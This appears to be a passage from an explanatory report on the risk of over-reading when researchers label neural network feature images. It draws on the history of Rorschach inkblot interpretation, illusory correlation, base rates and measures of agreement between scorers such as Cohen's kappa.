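# Guarding against over-reading in the interpretation of neural network feature images

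## Feature images, labels and the risk of over-reading

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "dog", by passing numbers through many layers of simple calculations. Training adjusts those calculations automatically over many examples, so nobody decides in advance what each part of the network will do. Interpretability researchers try to work this out afterwards. In one common method, a researcher finds or makes pictures that strongly activate one part of the network, studies them, and gives that part a name such as "curve detector" or "dog head detector".

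Feature images are often ambiguous, and the label a researcher gives one is an interpretation. Over-reading means giving a label that goes beyond what the evidence shows. Psychologists have studied how trained people interpret ambiguous material for about a century, mostly through the inkblot test that the Swiss psychiatrist Hermann Rorschach introduced in 1921. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) warned that inspecting visualizations by eye can become "a Rorschach test for a researcher" and reinforce the biases the researcher started with.

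### Units, activations and feature images

Every neuron in a network produces a number, called its activation, for each input. In an image network, the same neuron repeats at every position in the picture, and the copies together form a channel. Researchers also study directions, which are weighted combinations of the neurons in one layer. In this report, "unit" means a neuron, a channel or a direction. A feature is the property of the input that researchers think a unit responds to, such as curved lines, and a label is a short description of that feature written by a person or a model.

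A feature image is any picture that shows what a unit responds to. A feature visualization is a synthetic image, made by a computer that starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the unit's activation. Top-activating examples are the real images in a dataset that activate the unit most, or passages of text in the case of a language model. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) argue in *Feature Visualization* that synthetic images help to separate what causes an activation from what merely accompanies it. A photograph of a dog may also contain grass and a leash, and a researcher can't tell from the photograph alone which of them activated the unit. The advantage of dataset examples is that they are varied and a researcher can look at weak and middling activations as well as the strongest.

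A synthetic image can mislead because it shows an extreme case. Leavitt and Morcos retell an example from the researcher Ferenc Huszár about a neuron that responds to random visual static. The neuron's "optimal" image may be a plain gray square, because gray is the average of all static and so the most probable single image under the statistics of the noise. But no actual sample of static looks like a gray square, so someone who labeled the neuron "gray surfaces" based on that image would be wrong.

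Many units are also polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe one in GoogLeNet (also known as InceptionV1), an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection. Unit 55 in layer mixed4e responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and they found no subtle property that these share. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* includes another, which responds to turtle shells and fretted instruments. Olah and colleagues suggest that polysemantic units arise because spreading a feature over many neurons, which they call superposition, lets a network represent more features than it has neurons. They traced the signal from a fairly pure car detector in GoogLeNet to several neurons in the next layer that mostly respond to dogs.

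Partly because of polysemantic neurons, researchers now often label directions found by a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of single neurons. An SAE is a small second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large set. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note that these directions can be easier to interpret than single neurons but do not form a unique decomposition. Two SAEs trained separately on the same network can yield different directions. Someone still has to name each direction by looking at what activates it.

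### From activation to label: one worked case

A person made a choice at every stage of interpreting unit 143 in layer mixed4a of GoogLeNet. The unit is a useful example because *Feature Visualization* gives both the label a viewer would probably choose first and the paper's final label.

Researchers choose which network and which kind of unit to study. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, a later article on the same network, explains that it uses GoogLeNet because that network's neurons seem unusually meaningful, so labels may come more easily there than elsewhere. Researchers usually study single neurons, but the 2017 team found that random directions often look interpretable too, though less often than neurons do.

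To make the picture, the team also had to choose whether to excite a neuron at one position or a whole channel, and how strongly to constrain the image. With no constraint, the process produces noisy patterns that excite the unit but mean nothing to a viewer. A strong constraint produces realistic pictures, but it may then be unclear which parts came from the network and which from the constraint. Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability*, counts this constraint and the reduction of a high-dimensional state to something viewable as two layers of interpretation that occur before anyone looks at the picture.

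The first image of unit 143 contained two eyes and only downward-curving edges. A viewer might well conclude that the unit responds to the tops of dogs' heads. The team then generated several images at once, adding a term that rewards differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward-curving edges. The team changed its reading to fur texture and checked this against dataset images, which broadly agreed. One of those images showed a spoon whose texture and color were close enough to dog fur to activate the unit. However, the team warns in the same article that rewarding differences can itself introduce unrelated details, and gives eyes as an example.

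The labels "dog fur", "fur" and "fur-like texture and color" all fit the images, but they lead to different predictions. The feature's response to the spoon is a malfunction under the first label but an ordinary case under the last.

Finally, researchers choose which units to show readers. When the 2017 team published pictures of random directions, it noted in the caption that it had hand-picked them for interpretability. Not every publication is so open, and the review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) cautions that cherry-picked results do not demonstrate an understanding of a neuron. Leavitt and Morcos call the freedom to make such decisions "researcher degrees of freedom", a term from psychology. Even when every decision is honest, the label can drift toward what the researcher expected.

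### Reliability, validity, base rates and blinding

Psychologists call the consistency of a measurement its reliability. For labels, this mostly means agreement between people who judge the same unit. Unit 55 is a small example. In 2017 *Feature Visualization* described it as responding to cats, foxes and cars. Three years later *Zoom In*, which shares two authors with the earlier paper, listed cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs. The descriptions agree on cats and cars but differ on foxes and legs.

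Validity is the degree to which a score or label accurately describes what it claims to describe. If ten people saw only the first image of unit 143, they might all call it a dog head detector, and they would all be wrong despite agreeing perfectly. But labels that vary at random from one person to the next cannot all be right. *The Scientific Status of Projective Techniques* (Lilienfeld, Wood and Garb, 2000), a review of inkblots and similar tests, makes the same point about test scores, which cannot have high validity if their reliability is very low. In classical test theory, a score's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of its own reliability, so a score with a reliability of 0.49 can have a correlation of at most 0.7.

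A base rate is how often something occurs in a dataset as a whole. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 images in a dataset contain dogs. A unit responds strongly to 50 images, and five of those contain dogs. About five of any 50 images drawn at random would also contain dogs, even though five dogs on one page may look like a theme.

Base rates also affect how well a label holds up outside the test that supported it. Lilienfeld and colleagues explain that studies of psychological tests often compare equal-sized groups with and without a condition, whereas most conditions that clinicians look for are much rarer. The same arithmetic applies to a unit that fires on 80% of images with dogs and 20% of images without. In a test set where half the images contain dogs, four in five of the unit's activations are on images with dogs. In a collection where only 5% of images contain dogs, about one in six are (40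 of 230 activations per 1,000 images), so "dog detector" poorly describes what usually activates the unit.

A researcher who expects to find face units in a layer may see a face in a blurry oval, while a colleague without that expectation may see an egg. In blind labeling, the labelers do not know the hypothesis, where the unit came from, or whether the item is a decoy, because these facts could sway their judgment. A decoy looks like a real case but comes from noise, a random direction or an untrained network. If labelers confidently name 60 of 100 real units but also 50 of 100 decoys, the 60 is much less impressive. Using decoys is a form of null comparison, in which researchers run the same method on material that lacks what they are looking for. Labelers can also test a label on held-out examples, which are inputs that nobody used in writing it.

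### The two readers of an inkblot

In an inkblot test, the respondent looks at ten blots, one at a time, and answers the question "What might this be?" The clinician then interprets the answers. Lilienfeld and colleagues call the reasoning behind this the projective hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, people put something of their own personality into how they interpret an unclear picture, so an interpreter can supposedly "work in reverse" from the answer to the personality.

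A researcher with a feature image does both jobs.

| | Inkblot test | Feature image |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous material | Ink pressed between folded paper | A synthetic image or a set of top-activating examples |
| First reading | The respondent sees a fox's head | The researcher sees a dog's head |
| Second reading | The clinician infers a trait from the answer | The same researcher infers what the unit responds to and what it is for |
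| Subject of the conclusion | The respondent | The network |

In the inkblot test, the clinician wants to know what the respondent adds to the blot. Anything a researcher adds to a feature image likewise reflects the researcher, but the conclusion is about the network. The inkblot test also leaves a written record of the answers, which a second clinician can rescore, whereas a researcher may label a feature image in a moment and record only the label.

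Rorschach (1942), in *Psychodiagnostics*, the English edition of his 1921 book, recorded how the first reader can go wrong. Many of his subjects, including many healthy ones, named the blots without realizing that they were interpreting them, and some were astonished that anyone could see something different. People who first saw the first plate from several meters away often took it for the head of a fox, an answer that almost nobody gave at close range. They then found it very hard to see anything else when the plate came nearer.

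The second reader relies on rules that link signs to traits. For example, a clinician may take attention to tiny details as a sign of obsessiveness, or answers based on an inkblot's white spaces as a sign of a contrary streak (Scientific American, *What's Wrong with This Picture?*). Such a rule is useful only if people with the trait give that answer more often than others do. *Illusory Correlation* (Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld, 2015) summarizes experiments in which students reported links between inkblot answers and personal characteristics in materials arranged to contain none. Practicing clinicians believed in the same links.

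Watts and colleagues explain the mistake with a table of four cells: sign and trait together, sign without trait, trait without sign, and neither. People attend mostly to the first cell, but judging a correlation requires all four. Top-activating examples make the mistake harder to avoid because they include only inputs on which the unit fired. A labeler looking at a page of furry dogs cannot see how many other furry dogs left the unit inactive.

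The second reading of a feature image usually involves more than naming a property. A picture alone doesn't support any of the three assumptions that Leavitt and Morcos say visualizations encourage: that the picture is representative of the neuron's behavior, that the neuron handles a clearly bounded part of the task, and that the neuron's behavior is representative of the whole network.

### Where the analogy breaks

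There is no correct answer to what an inkblot depicts, but anyone with access to a network can measure a unit's activation. A synthetic feature image is causally connected to that activation because the optimization changed the image's pixels to raise it. Researchers can also run the same input again without the first run affecting the second, whereas a person shown the same inkblot twice remembers the first time. They can make as many new inputs as they like.

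Olah and colleagues tested a family of units in GoogLeNet that they had labeled curve detectors. Synthetic images and dataset examples both showed curves, as the label predicts. The team then drew artificial curves of varying orientation, curvature and background. Each unit fired only near its expected orientation, and did not fire strongly for straight lines or sharp corners. When they rotated a photograph, one unit gradually stopped firing and the unit for the next orientation started. They also found a procedure for detecting curves in the weights that feed these units, and saw that later units for circles and spirals use the curve detectors as expected. Finally, they set the weights by hand to match their account of the procedure, and the resulting units behaved much like the originals.

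Researchers can test a unit's label far more thoroughly than an inkblot interpreter could test a reading. The label is falsifiable because a researcher who understands a group of connected units should be able to predict what will change after an edit to the weights. But testing takes a lot of work, and Olah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the tests become laborious for more abstract units. They also acknowledge that even the full set does not rule out a rare second kind of input that excites a curve detector. The results of interventions need interpretation as well. Hu and colleagues point out that when researchers disable one component of a network, later components can partly compensate, so the change in output reflects both the loss and the compensation. The inkblot comparison therefore applies most closely to researchers who label a unit from its pictures and don't test the label.

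### Two forms of over-reading

A labeler can see a theme in images that share nothing beyond what chance would produce. The risk is probably greatest where the images are least clear, as in one of GoogLeNet's last layers, where the appendix to *Feature Visualization* describes them as "mostly nonsensical collages". Decoys are the natural check, since labelers who find themes in noise will probably find false ones elsewhere too. A confident label for pure noise is a mistake, but a sensible label for a random direction in a trained network may not be, because that direction combines neurons that respond to real things.

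A labeler can also credit a real pattern to the wrong cause. The first image of unit 143 did contain eyes, and any number of blind labelers would have reported them, but the unit turned out to respond mostly to fur. The pattern may instead come from a property that usually accompanies the one in the label, the constraint that made the image look natural, or the make-up of the dataset. Clinicians make the same mistake with drawing tests. Scientific American reports that they tend to attribute mental illness to many normal people who simply draw badly.

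Decoys may not catch this second error, because the labeler has described the picture correctly. Catching it requires inputs that contain only one of the possible causes. If the candidates for unit 143 are a dog's head and fur, these inputs could be a hairless dog and a fur coat. A label that passes this test may still overstate the unit's role. Hu and colleagues distinguish information that a network represents from information that it uses, and a unit can respond to fur without affecting whether the network's output is "dog". To test for an effect, a researcher has to change or remove the unit's activation and see whether the output changes.

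## Inkblot interpreters put to the test, 1921 to 1976

Nobody can measure what an inkblot depicts, so psychologists had to test inkblot interpretation by comparing interpreters' conclusions with independent facts about the respondents. Some hid the respondent's identity from the interpreter. Others created test material in which signs and traits were unconnected, and recorded which connections people reported anyway. The results counted against the interpreters, who nevertheless had serious arguments in their defense.

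### The ten cards

Rorschach made his blots by throwing ink onto paper and folding the sheet. The shapes were accidental, but he selected the ones that prompted interpretations. A blot had to be simple enough to score, and its composition had to suggest something, because otherwise many people dismissed it as just ink. He preferred symmetrical blots partly for the same reason.

*Bats and Dancing Bears* (Najafi and Zillmer, 2001), an interview with the neuropsychologist Eric Zillmer, gives a more mundane reason for the number of cards. Rorschach submitted dozens of blots, but he was paying for the printing himself and could afford only ten, five in color and five in black and white. Printing also introduced shading that he had not planned, and he decided to see whether it contributed to people's answers. Shading became a standard part of the test. The psychiatrist Dimsdale (2013), in *Anatomy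 of Malice*, lists it with form, color and response time among the things an examiner attends to.

Each answer a person gives is called a response, and the written record of all their responses is called a protocol. As Dimsdale explains, the examiner also asks what in the blot led the person to each answer. Rorschach's normal subjects usually gave 15 to 30 responses, and a session took 20 to 30 minutes.

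Rorschach left the object a person named until last. He first scored whether the response used the whole blot, a common detail, an unusual detail or the white space. He then scored what had determined the response: the blot's form, its color, or a sense of movement. On the third card, for example, many people saw two waiters carrying a champagne bucket. If a person took some separate fish-shaped blots as the waiters' legs, Rorschach scored a movement response, because he thought only a felt sense of motion would let someone overlook the gap between legs and body. If the person pointed to the arms and ignored the "legs", he scored the response as form alone.

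Rorschach knew that scoring responses to the inkblots left a lot to the examiner's judgment. He called movement the "thorniest problem in the entire experiment" and warned that the observer's "personal equation" could easily warp the results. To judge whether a response fitted the shape of the blot, he used the answers of 100 normal subjects as a baseline. He based his conclusions on 405 people and described some of the groups as far too small.

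He was bolder about what some scores meant. He wrote that people who saw figures stretching upwards were active and self-assertive, while those who saw bent or burdened figures were passive and resigned. He gave no numbers for this rule. He remarked that control experiments would be helpful, but left them to others when he died in April 1922, aged 37.

### The projective hypothesis and the rival systems

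Rorschach thought his experiment tested perception and had little to do with imagination. American psychologists later treated the cards as a projective test. Lilienfeld and colleagues distinguish two versions of the projective hypothesis. The stronger follows Sigmund Freud, who in 1911 described projection as a defense in which people unconsciously attribute their own unwelcome traits and impulses to others. Laboratory studies have given that idea little support. The weaker version holds only that people's traits, needs and experiences influence how they interpret ambiguous things. Few psychologists dispute it, and most projective tests require only this version.

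But even if personality influences people's answers, it may not be possible to infer their personality from those answers, because very different people can give the same one. According to Najafi and Zillmer, more than half of all people say the fifth card looks like a bat. Hermann Göring, the most senior Nazi on trial at Nuremberg, gave the same answer.

Rorschach's early death left nobody in charge of the method. Bruno Klopfer, a German immigrant, built the most popular American system, and Samuel Beck, Marguerite Hertz, David Rapaport and Zygmunt Piotrowski developed others. These systems differed in how to give, score and interpret the test. Garb, Wood and colleagues report in *Roots of the Rorschach controversy* (2005) that Klopfer refused to include norms, meaning tables of how ordinary people respond. Beck and Rapaport included them, but from small and unrepresentative samples. Clinicians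 could therefore hardly tell whether a supposedly pathological answer was common among healthy people. The systems remained separate until the psychologist John Exner combined parts of them in 1974.

### The case for the interpreters

Klopfer argued that clinicians could validate the Rorschach by interpreting a protocol while knowing nothing else about the patient, then comparing the interpretation with the case notes. If the two appeared consistent, the test had passed. Garb and colleagues call this informal validation. Many clinicians tried it and were impressed. In 1962, Time's *Reaching Beyond Rorschach* reported that most psychiatrists and psychologists still rated the test highly, though even experts often disagreed about the results.

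One merit of Klopfer's procedure is that the interpreter starts blind. But the same interpreter then judges whether the reading fits the patient's history, knowing both. The interpreter doesn't compare the reading with other patients' histories, and nobody has decided beforehand what would count as a miss. A researcher who labels a unit and then looks for confirmation in more of its top-activating examples is in much the same position.

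Interpreters also argued that the material was too rich for ordinary statistics. Klopfer held that no single score had a simple relationship to personality, and that a skilled interpreter had to combine many scores into one picture. Morris Krugman, the first president of the Rorschach Institute, which Klopfer founded, concluded in 1949 that "validation must be by clinical rather than by mathematical processes". Helen Sargent, another supporter, wrote in 1953 that the Rorschach was a clinical technique, not a psychometric method (quoted in Acklin and McDowell). On that view, it made little sense to fault the Rorschach for failing the standards of a psychological test.

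The argument from richness is right that a weak correlation for each score does not prove the whole protocol useless, because two scores that are uninformative alone can be informative together. But researchers can test the whole protocol by giving it to experts, letting them combine the scores however they like, and checking their conclusions. Garb and colleagues make this point against a 2001 version of the argument, according to which research on such individualized judgments was virtually impossible.

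Supporters had some favorable research too. In their 1938 article *The Diagnostic Validity of the Rorschach Test*, Benjamin and Ebaugh criticized earlier statistical studies, compared Rorschach diagnoses with clinical diagnoses in 50 cases, and found a high degree of validity. How much such a comparison shows depends on how clinicians reached their diagnoses and on the mix of patients. If 40 of 50 patients in a ward have schizophrenia, someone who gives that diagnosis every time will be right in 80% of cases without using the test.

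### What interpreters could tell from a protocol alone

Klopfer had said that the most gifted interpreters could extract everything important about a person from the Rorschach alone, without interviews or other tests. In the most direct test of this claim, Wayne Holtzman and Saul Sells (1954) gave Klopfer, Piotrowski and other leading experts the test records of cadets at a flight training school, and asked them to pick out the cadets with overt personality disturbances. Garb and colleagues report that the experts were no more accurate than chance. Clinicians normally meet their patients, but the study tested the ability Klopfer had claimed, which was to interpret the Rorschach without doing so.

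Willner (1956) tested whether the richness of a protocol helped interpreters. Five staff psychologists from two Veterans Administration facilities, each with at least five years of Rorschach experience, interpreted the protocols of 15 people. They worked from different amounts of information, ranging from as little as a summary of scores, or just the main noun from each response, to the whole record except for the follow-up questions. The interpretations differed from one psychologist to another, but extra information made no apparent difference. With only five interpreters, the study could easily have missed a small benefit, but if interpretation depends on the richness of the full record, the benefit should be large.

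Other researchers used matching. In at least three studies between 1942 and 1955, clinicians tried to pair written personality descriptions with the protocols that other people had based them on. The same design works with case histories. Matching removes the main weakness of informal validation, because a vague description fits several protocols and so doesn't help anyone choose between them. It also makes chance performance easy to calculate. With *n* protocols and *n* histories, a random pairing gets each protocol right with probability 1/*n*, so the expected number of correct pairs is *n* × 1/*n* = 1, whatever the value of *n*. Five correct pairs out of ten would be impressive, but one would be no better than chance. Even a good score doesn't show which statements were accurate, since a single giveaway, such as a doctor's vocabulary, may be enough to make a match.

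In 1959 Kenneth Little and Edwin Shneidman published a broader comparison. Experts on the Rorschach and three other tests interpreted the test records of men they had not met, and other clinicians interpreted the same men's life histories. The conclusions from the tests agreed only modestly with those from the histories.

By then many supporters had moved to a more modest claim, that the Rorschach was weak on its own but useful in combination with interviews and other tests. Garb and colleagues report that many studies since the 1940s have not supported this claim. In one from 1985, judges tried to distinguish between groups of patients, such as people with bipolar disorder and people with schizophrenia. They used the Rorschach, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), which is a long true-or-false questionnaire, or both. Judges were right 58% of the time with only the Rorschach,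 76% with only the MMPI, and 74% with both. The difference between using the MMPI alone and using both tests is small enough to be chance.

Arthur Jensen, an educational psychologist, reviewed the research in 1965 and reported that experts did no better than beginners. He suggested measuring progress in clinical psychology by "the speed and thoroughness with which it gets over the Rorschach". Later studies also found no advantage for experts over graduate students still learning the test. One likely reason is that interpreters rarely found out when they were wrong. A clinician who reads hidden hostility into a patient's responses can practice for 30 years without ever finding out clearly whether the hostility was there.

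### The Nuremberg records

Twenty-one Nuremberg defendants took the Rorschach in 1945. The prison psychiatrist, Douglas Kelley, and the prison psychologist, Gustave Gilbert, gave the test largely because they wanted to publish on the Nazi personality, and the court never used the results. Najafi and Zillmer report that a feud between the two men kept the records out of print, while Gilbert tried to recruit ten other psychologists to interpret them.

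Interpreters who knew whose protocols they were reading found plenty of pathology. Rudolf Hess, Hitler's former deputy, saw in one blot a savage's mask with a devilish look and a red beard. According to Discover, Florence Miale and Michael Selzer found in this response "the remnants of a violent, excitable, unrelated emotionality". They may have been partly right, since Zillmer names Hess as the clearest exception to the general absence of severe disturbance in the group. But Hess's paranoia and his claims of amnesia were well known by then, so their description of him as disturbed doesn't show how much they learned from the blot.

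In a 1976 study, the psychologist Molly Harrower mixed the Nuremberg protocols with protocols from people who were not Nazis, including some Unitarian ministers, and removed the names. She then asked ten Rorschach experts to work out which came from the war criminals. They did no better than chance.

The experts may have been unable to read personality from a protocol, or the Nazi leaders may have had no common personality to find. Harrower favored the second explanation and concluded that no single abnormal personality could explain Nazi behavior. Zillmer, who later wrote a book with her on the records, agrees that the leaders were more different from each other than alike. A sorting task can't separate these explanations unless it includes cases that a competent reader should recognize, such as protocols from patients with an obvious thought disorder. The study is stronger evidence against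 the earlier readings, because experts who weren't given the names could not see the Nazi character that the earlier interpreters believed they saw in the protocols.

*Rorschach Records of Nazi War Criminals* (1989), a reanalysis with newer scoring methods, found that earlier researchers had both read too much into the records and missed meaningful differences between defendants' protocols. An interpreter looking for a single Nazi type would be prone to both errors.

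### Descriptions that fit anyone and signs of rare conditions

Informal validation can also succeed because the description would fit almost anybody. In 1949 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality questionnaire and later gave each of them what looked like an individual report. The reports were identical, and Forer had taken most of the sentences from an astrology book. The reports included remarks about wanting to be liked and having unused abilities. On a scale from 0 to 5, the students rated the description's accuracy at about 4.3 on average.

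A clinician who compares a blind reading with the case notes can make the same mistake as Forer's students. Nearly any psychiatric file will seem to confirm the reading "struggles with feelings of inadequacy". To guard against this, the clinician can check how often judges accept the same description for somebody else. If they accept it for 90% of the right patients and 85% of the wrong ones, it contains hardly any information about the patient. A label such as "textures" needs the same check, because many units in an image network respond to some kind of texture.

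Paul Meehl and Albert Rosen showed in 1955 that even a sign connected to a condition can mislead when the condition is rare. Lilienfeld and colleagues give suicidal plans as one example of a rare condition that clinicians want to detect. Suppose an inkblot sign appears in 70% of patients with such a plan and 20% of patients without one. Like the "dog detector" label, the sign would look good in a study with equal numbers of both, where about 78% of the patients who showed it would have a plan.

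Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have a plan. The sign appears in 14 of those 20 and in 196 of the other 980, so only one in 15 of the 210 patients with the sign has a plan. A clinician who relies on the sign classifies 798 patients correctly (14 with a plan and 784 without). A clinician who ignores it and says nobody has a plan classifies 980 correctly.

Meehl and Rosen gave a general rule for this. Let *P* be the proportion of patients with the condition, *h* the proportion of them who show the sign, and *f* the proportion of other patients who show it. A patient with the sign is more likely than not to have the condition only if

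*P* / (1 − *P*) > *f* / *h*.

In the example, *f* / *h* is 0.2 / 0.7, or about 0.29, so the condition would have to affect more than 22% of patients, and it affects only 2%. The sign can still be useful, because the 210 patients who show it include most of those in danger. A clinic might sensibly interview them all, since missing a case is far worse than having an unnecessary conversation. But the sign doesn't justify writing "has a suicidal plan" in a patient's file.

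### How students rediscovered the clinicians' signs

Many clinicians reported seeing the signs work, even though these results suggest the signs were weak. Loren and Jean Chapman explained why with two sets of experiments, which Watts and colleagues describe in detail.

The Chapmans began in 1967 with the Draw-a-Person test, in which clinicians infer personality traits from a patient's drawings of people. They asked clinical psychologists which features of a drawing went with which symptoms and traits. The psychologists largely agreed with each other. For instance, 91% said that atypical eyes indicated suspiciousness, and 82% said that a large or emphasized head indicated intelligence. The manuals for the test gave similar rules. Researchers had looked for these links in many earlier studies and failed to find them.

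The Chapmans then showed drawings to undergraduates. Each drawing came with two statements about the person who had supposedly made it, such as that he was suspicious of other people or worried about how manly he was. The statements came from six symptoms that the clinicians had linked to features of drawings. The Chapmans assigned the statements to the drawings at random, so the set contained no systematic link between symptoms and features.

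After looking through all the drawings, the students had to report which features had gone with which symptoms. They listed the same associations as the clinicians, such as atypical eyes with suspiciousness and broad shoulders with manliness. The drawings and symptoms had been paired at random, yet within a few minutes the students had formed the same beliefs as clinicians with years of practice.

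The Chapmans called this error illusory correlation, meaning that observers report a link that is absent, is weaker than they think, or runs the opposite way. They attributed it to associations people already held. Eyes suggest watchfulness and heads suggest brains, so a drawing that fits the association seems like evidence for it.

In 1969 the Chapmans repeated the experiment with inkblots. They chose homosexuality as the trait because American psychiatry then classified it as a disorder and clinicians claimed to recognize it from the Rorschach. The great majority of the clinicians named responses such as feminine clothing, genitals or figures of ambiguous sex as signs. The Chapmans then showed undergraduates Rorschach responses paired with personal statements, arranged so that the correlation between them was zero. The students again reported the same signs as the clinicians.

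People with no clinical experience came to believe in the same signs, so experience isn't needed to explain why clinicians believed in them. Agreement among clinicians is therefore weak evidence that a sign is valid. The 91 percent who agreed about eyes could have done so because they had all grown up with the same associations. The experiments do not directly show how any particular clinician came to believe in a sign.

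In a 1976 experiment by Dowling and Graham, students with training reported more false associations than students without it. The experiment used the MMPI rather than a projective test, and paired the names of its scales with ten statements about behavior, such as "often complains about his health", so that no statement went with one scale more than with another. Undergraduates reported a link for six of the ten statements, and graduate students who had completed a course on the MMPI reported a link for nine. The experiment compared only students, so it doesn't show the effect of 20 years of practice. It suggests, though, that learning a test's vocabulary can give people more associations to see in the data.

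Other researchers found illusory correlations with sentence-completion tests and handwriting analysis. Strong feelings can have a similar effect to training. In 1989 Tomarken, Mineka and Cook showed women slides of snakes or spiders, mushrooms and flowers, each followed by a tone, an electric shock or nothing. Shocks were equally likely after every kind of slide, but women who were very afraid of snakes or spiders overestimated how often shocks had followed those slides.

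### Four cells and one memorable coincidence

Checking a supposed link between a sign and a trait means counting all four combinations of the two. Suppose a clinic has drawings from 200 patients, 60 of whom are suspicious.

| | Suspicious | Not suspicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical eyes | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Ordinary eyes | 36 | 84 | 120 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

Of the 80 patients who drew atypical eyes, 24 (30%) are suspicious. Of the 120 who drew ordinary eyes, 36 (also 30%) are suspicious, so how a patient drew the eyes does not help predict suspiciousness. In general, the two traits in a two-by-two table are unrelated when the products of the two diagonal pairs of cells are equal. Here, 24 × 84 and 56 × 36 are both 2,016.

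Yet the clinic's psychologist can accurately recall 24 suspicious patients who drew strange eyes. Watts and colleagues call the resulting error the "fallacy of positive instances". A case with both the sign and the trait confirms an expectation and is easy to remember. A suspicious patient who drew ordinary eyes does not stand out, and a trusting patient who drew ordinary eyes is even less noticeable. Confirmation bias makes the imbalance worse, because someone who already believes in the sign will look for more examples of it. The psychologist neglects the bottom row, which contains the patients without the sign, but needs it to know how common suspiciousness is among them.

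Some researchers think this tendency was an advantage during human evolution. Mistaking a snake for a branch can be fatal, while the reverse mistake does little harm, so natural selection may favor people who see too many connections. The same argument may help explain why people see patterns in pure noise. It gives no reason to trust these connections in a clinic, where a false one can lead a clinician to diagnose a healthy person with a disorder.

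In 2002, Weiner, Spielberger and Abeles defended the Rorschach by asking how likely it was that so many psychologists in so many places had used it for so long solely because of illusory correlation. Garb and colleagues reply that other practices also lasted because people sincerely vouched for them. Kepler was impressed by the results of his horoscopes, and surgeons who performed lobotomies reported that most of their patients improved. The defenders are right that a test with a long history of use may have some value, and Garb and colleagues accept that a few Rorschach scores can help detect disordered thinking. But long use can't show which scores those are. Most Rorschach users in the 1950s also believed in "color shock", a supposed sign of disturbance in people's reactions to the colored cards, which later research discredited.

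### Attempts to train the bias away

In the 1970s, researchers tested whether warnings reduce a related error, hindsight bias, in which people who know how something turned out overestimate how predictable it was. They explained the bias to participants and told them not to let it influence their answers. The warnings made little difference, probably because people have little awareness of their own blind spots. When Watts and colleagues reviewed the subject in 2015, they knew of no similar study of warnings against illusory correlation.

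Hal Arkes proposed in 1981 that clinicians learn some Bayesian statistics, which would force them to combine the base rate of a condition with the strength of the sign, and so to use all four cells. His proposal addresses the right mistake, but Watts and colleagues report that nobody had yet tested it experimentally. In the most encouraging result they cite, Matute, Yarritu and Vadillo found in 2011 that people reported fewer illusory correlations if they understood the conditions under which they tend to misjudge how events are related. That knowledge is more specific than a general warning to be careful. A clinician with that knowledge might ask for the drawings of patients who are not suspicious before deciding what the eyes mean.

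## Standardized scoring and agreement between scorers, 1974 to 2005

Early Rorschach interpreters could combine the details of a protocol however they liked, and nobody could retrace their reasoning. John Exner's *The Rorschach: A Comprehensive System* (1974) gave one set of rules for administering the test, coding each response and adding up the codes. His system dominated teaching and practice in the 1980s and into the 1990s, according to Viglione and Meyer, two of its defenders. Textbooks credited it with ending disagreements between scorers. Psychologists argued from 1996 over whether it had, and much of the argument was about how to measure agreement.

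### What Exner put in writing

Under Exner's rules, an examiner follows a narrowly defined procedure and writes down the person's exact words. Wood, Nezworski and Stejskal (1996) point out in *The Comprehensive System for the Rorschach* that earlier research had found that an examiner's manner could influence what people saw in the cards.

A scorer then codes each response by the manual's definitions and enters the codes in a grid, with one row per response. The column totals are the summary scores, which go onto a page called the structural summary, together with ratios and indexes calculated from them. *An Examination of Interrater Reliability for Scoring the Rorschach Comprehensive System* (Meyer, Hilsenroth and colleagues, 2002) covers 165 such scores from the two latest versions of the structural summary.

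Exner took the Egocentricity Index as a sign of self-focus. The scorer multiplies the number of reflections (such as trees mirrored in a lake) by three, adds the number of pairs (such as two bears), and divides by the total number of responses. Someone who gives 20 responses, including one reflection and six pairs, gets (3 + 6) / 20 = 0.45. If a second scorer counts the reflection as a pair instead, the index falls to 7 / 20 = 0.35.

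Exner also attached written interpretations to particular scores. In the 1991 edition, a single reflection was enough for a statement that the person tended to overvalue themselves. Researchers could test a published rule like this far more easily than a clinician's private impression, though the rule might be wrong and the system's norms later drew heavy criticism.

### Coding one response

Suppose a man looks at a colored card and says the whole blot is an abstract painting. When the examiner asks what made it look like that, he mentions the colors and the smudgy light and dark areas first, and a rough outline last. A scorer might write "Wv CF.YFo Art", an example code from Meyer and colleagues.

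| Code | The scorer's decision |
|---|---|
| W | He used the whole blot |
| v | The object has no definite shape |
| CF | Color mattered more than shape |
| YF | Light and dark shading also mattered more than shape |
| o | The answer fits the blot in an ordinary way |
| Art | The content is a work of art |

If the person taking the test had stressed the outline and mentioned the colors second, the scorer would have written FC instead of CF. The scorer leaves 52 other categories, such as movement, texture and animals, blank. Two scorers will agree about most of these blanks for almost any response, which makes agreement look better than it is.

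### Four measures of agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of responses on which two scorers match. Suppose they look for one rare code in 100 responses.

| | Second scorer: present | Second scorer: absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First scorer: present | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| First scorer: absent | 5 | 86 | 91 |
| Total | 9 | 91 | 100 |

Both scorers saw the code in 4 responses and neither saw it in 86, so percent agreement is 90%. But they agreed on only 4 of the 14 responses in which at least one of them saw the code.

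Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for chance. If *A* is the observed agreement and *C* is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*).

Each scorer marks 9% of the responses. If they did so at random, both would mark 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.0081 of the responses and neither would mark 0.91 × 0.91 = 0.8281 of them, so *C* is 0.8362. Kappa is therefore 0.0638 / 0.1638, or about 0.39. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

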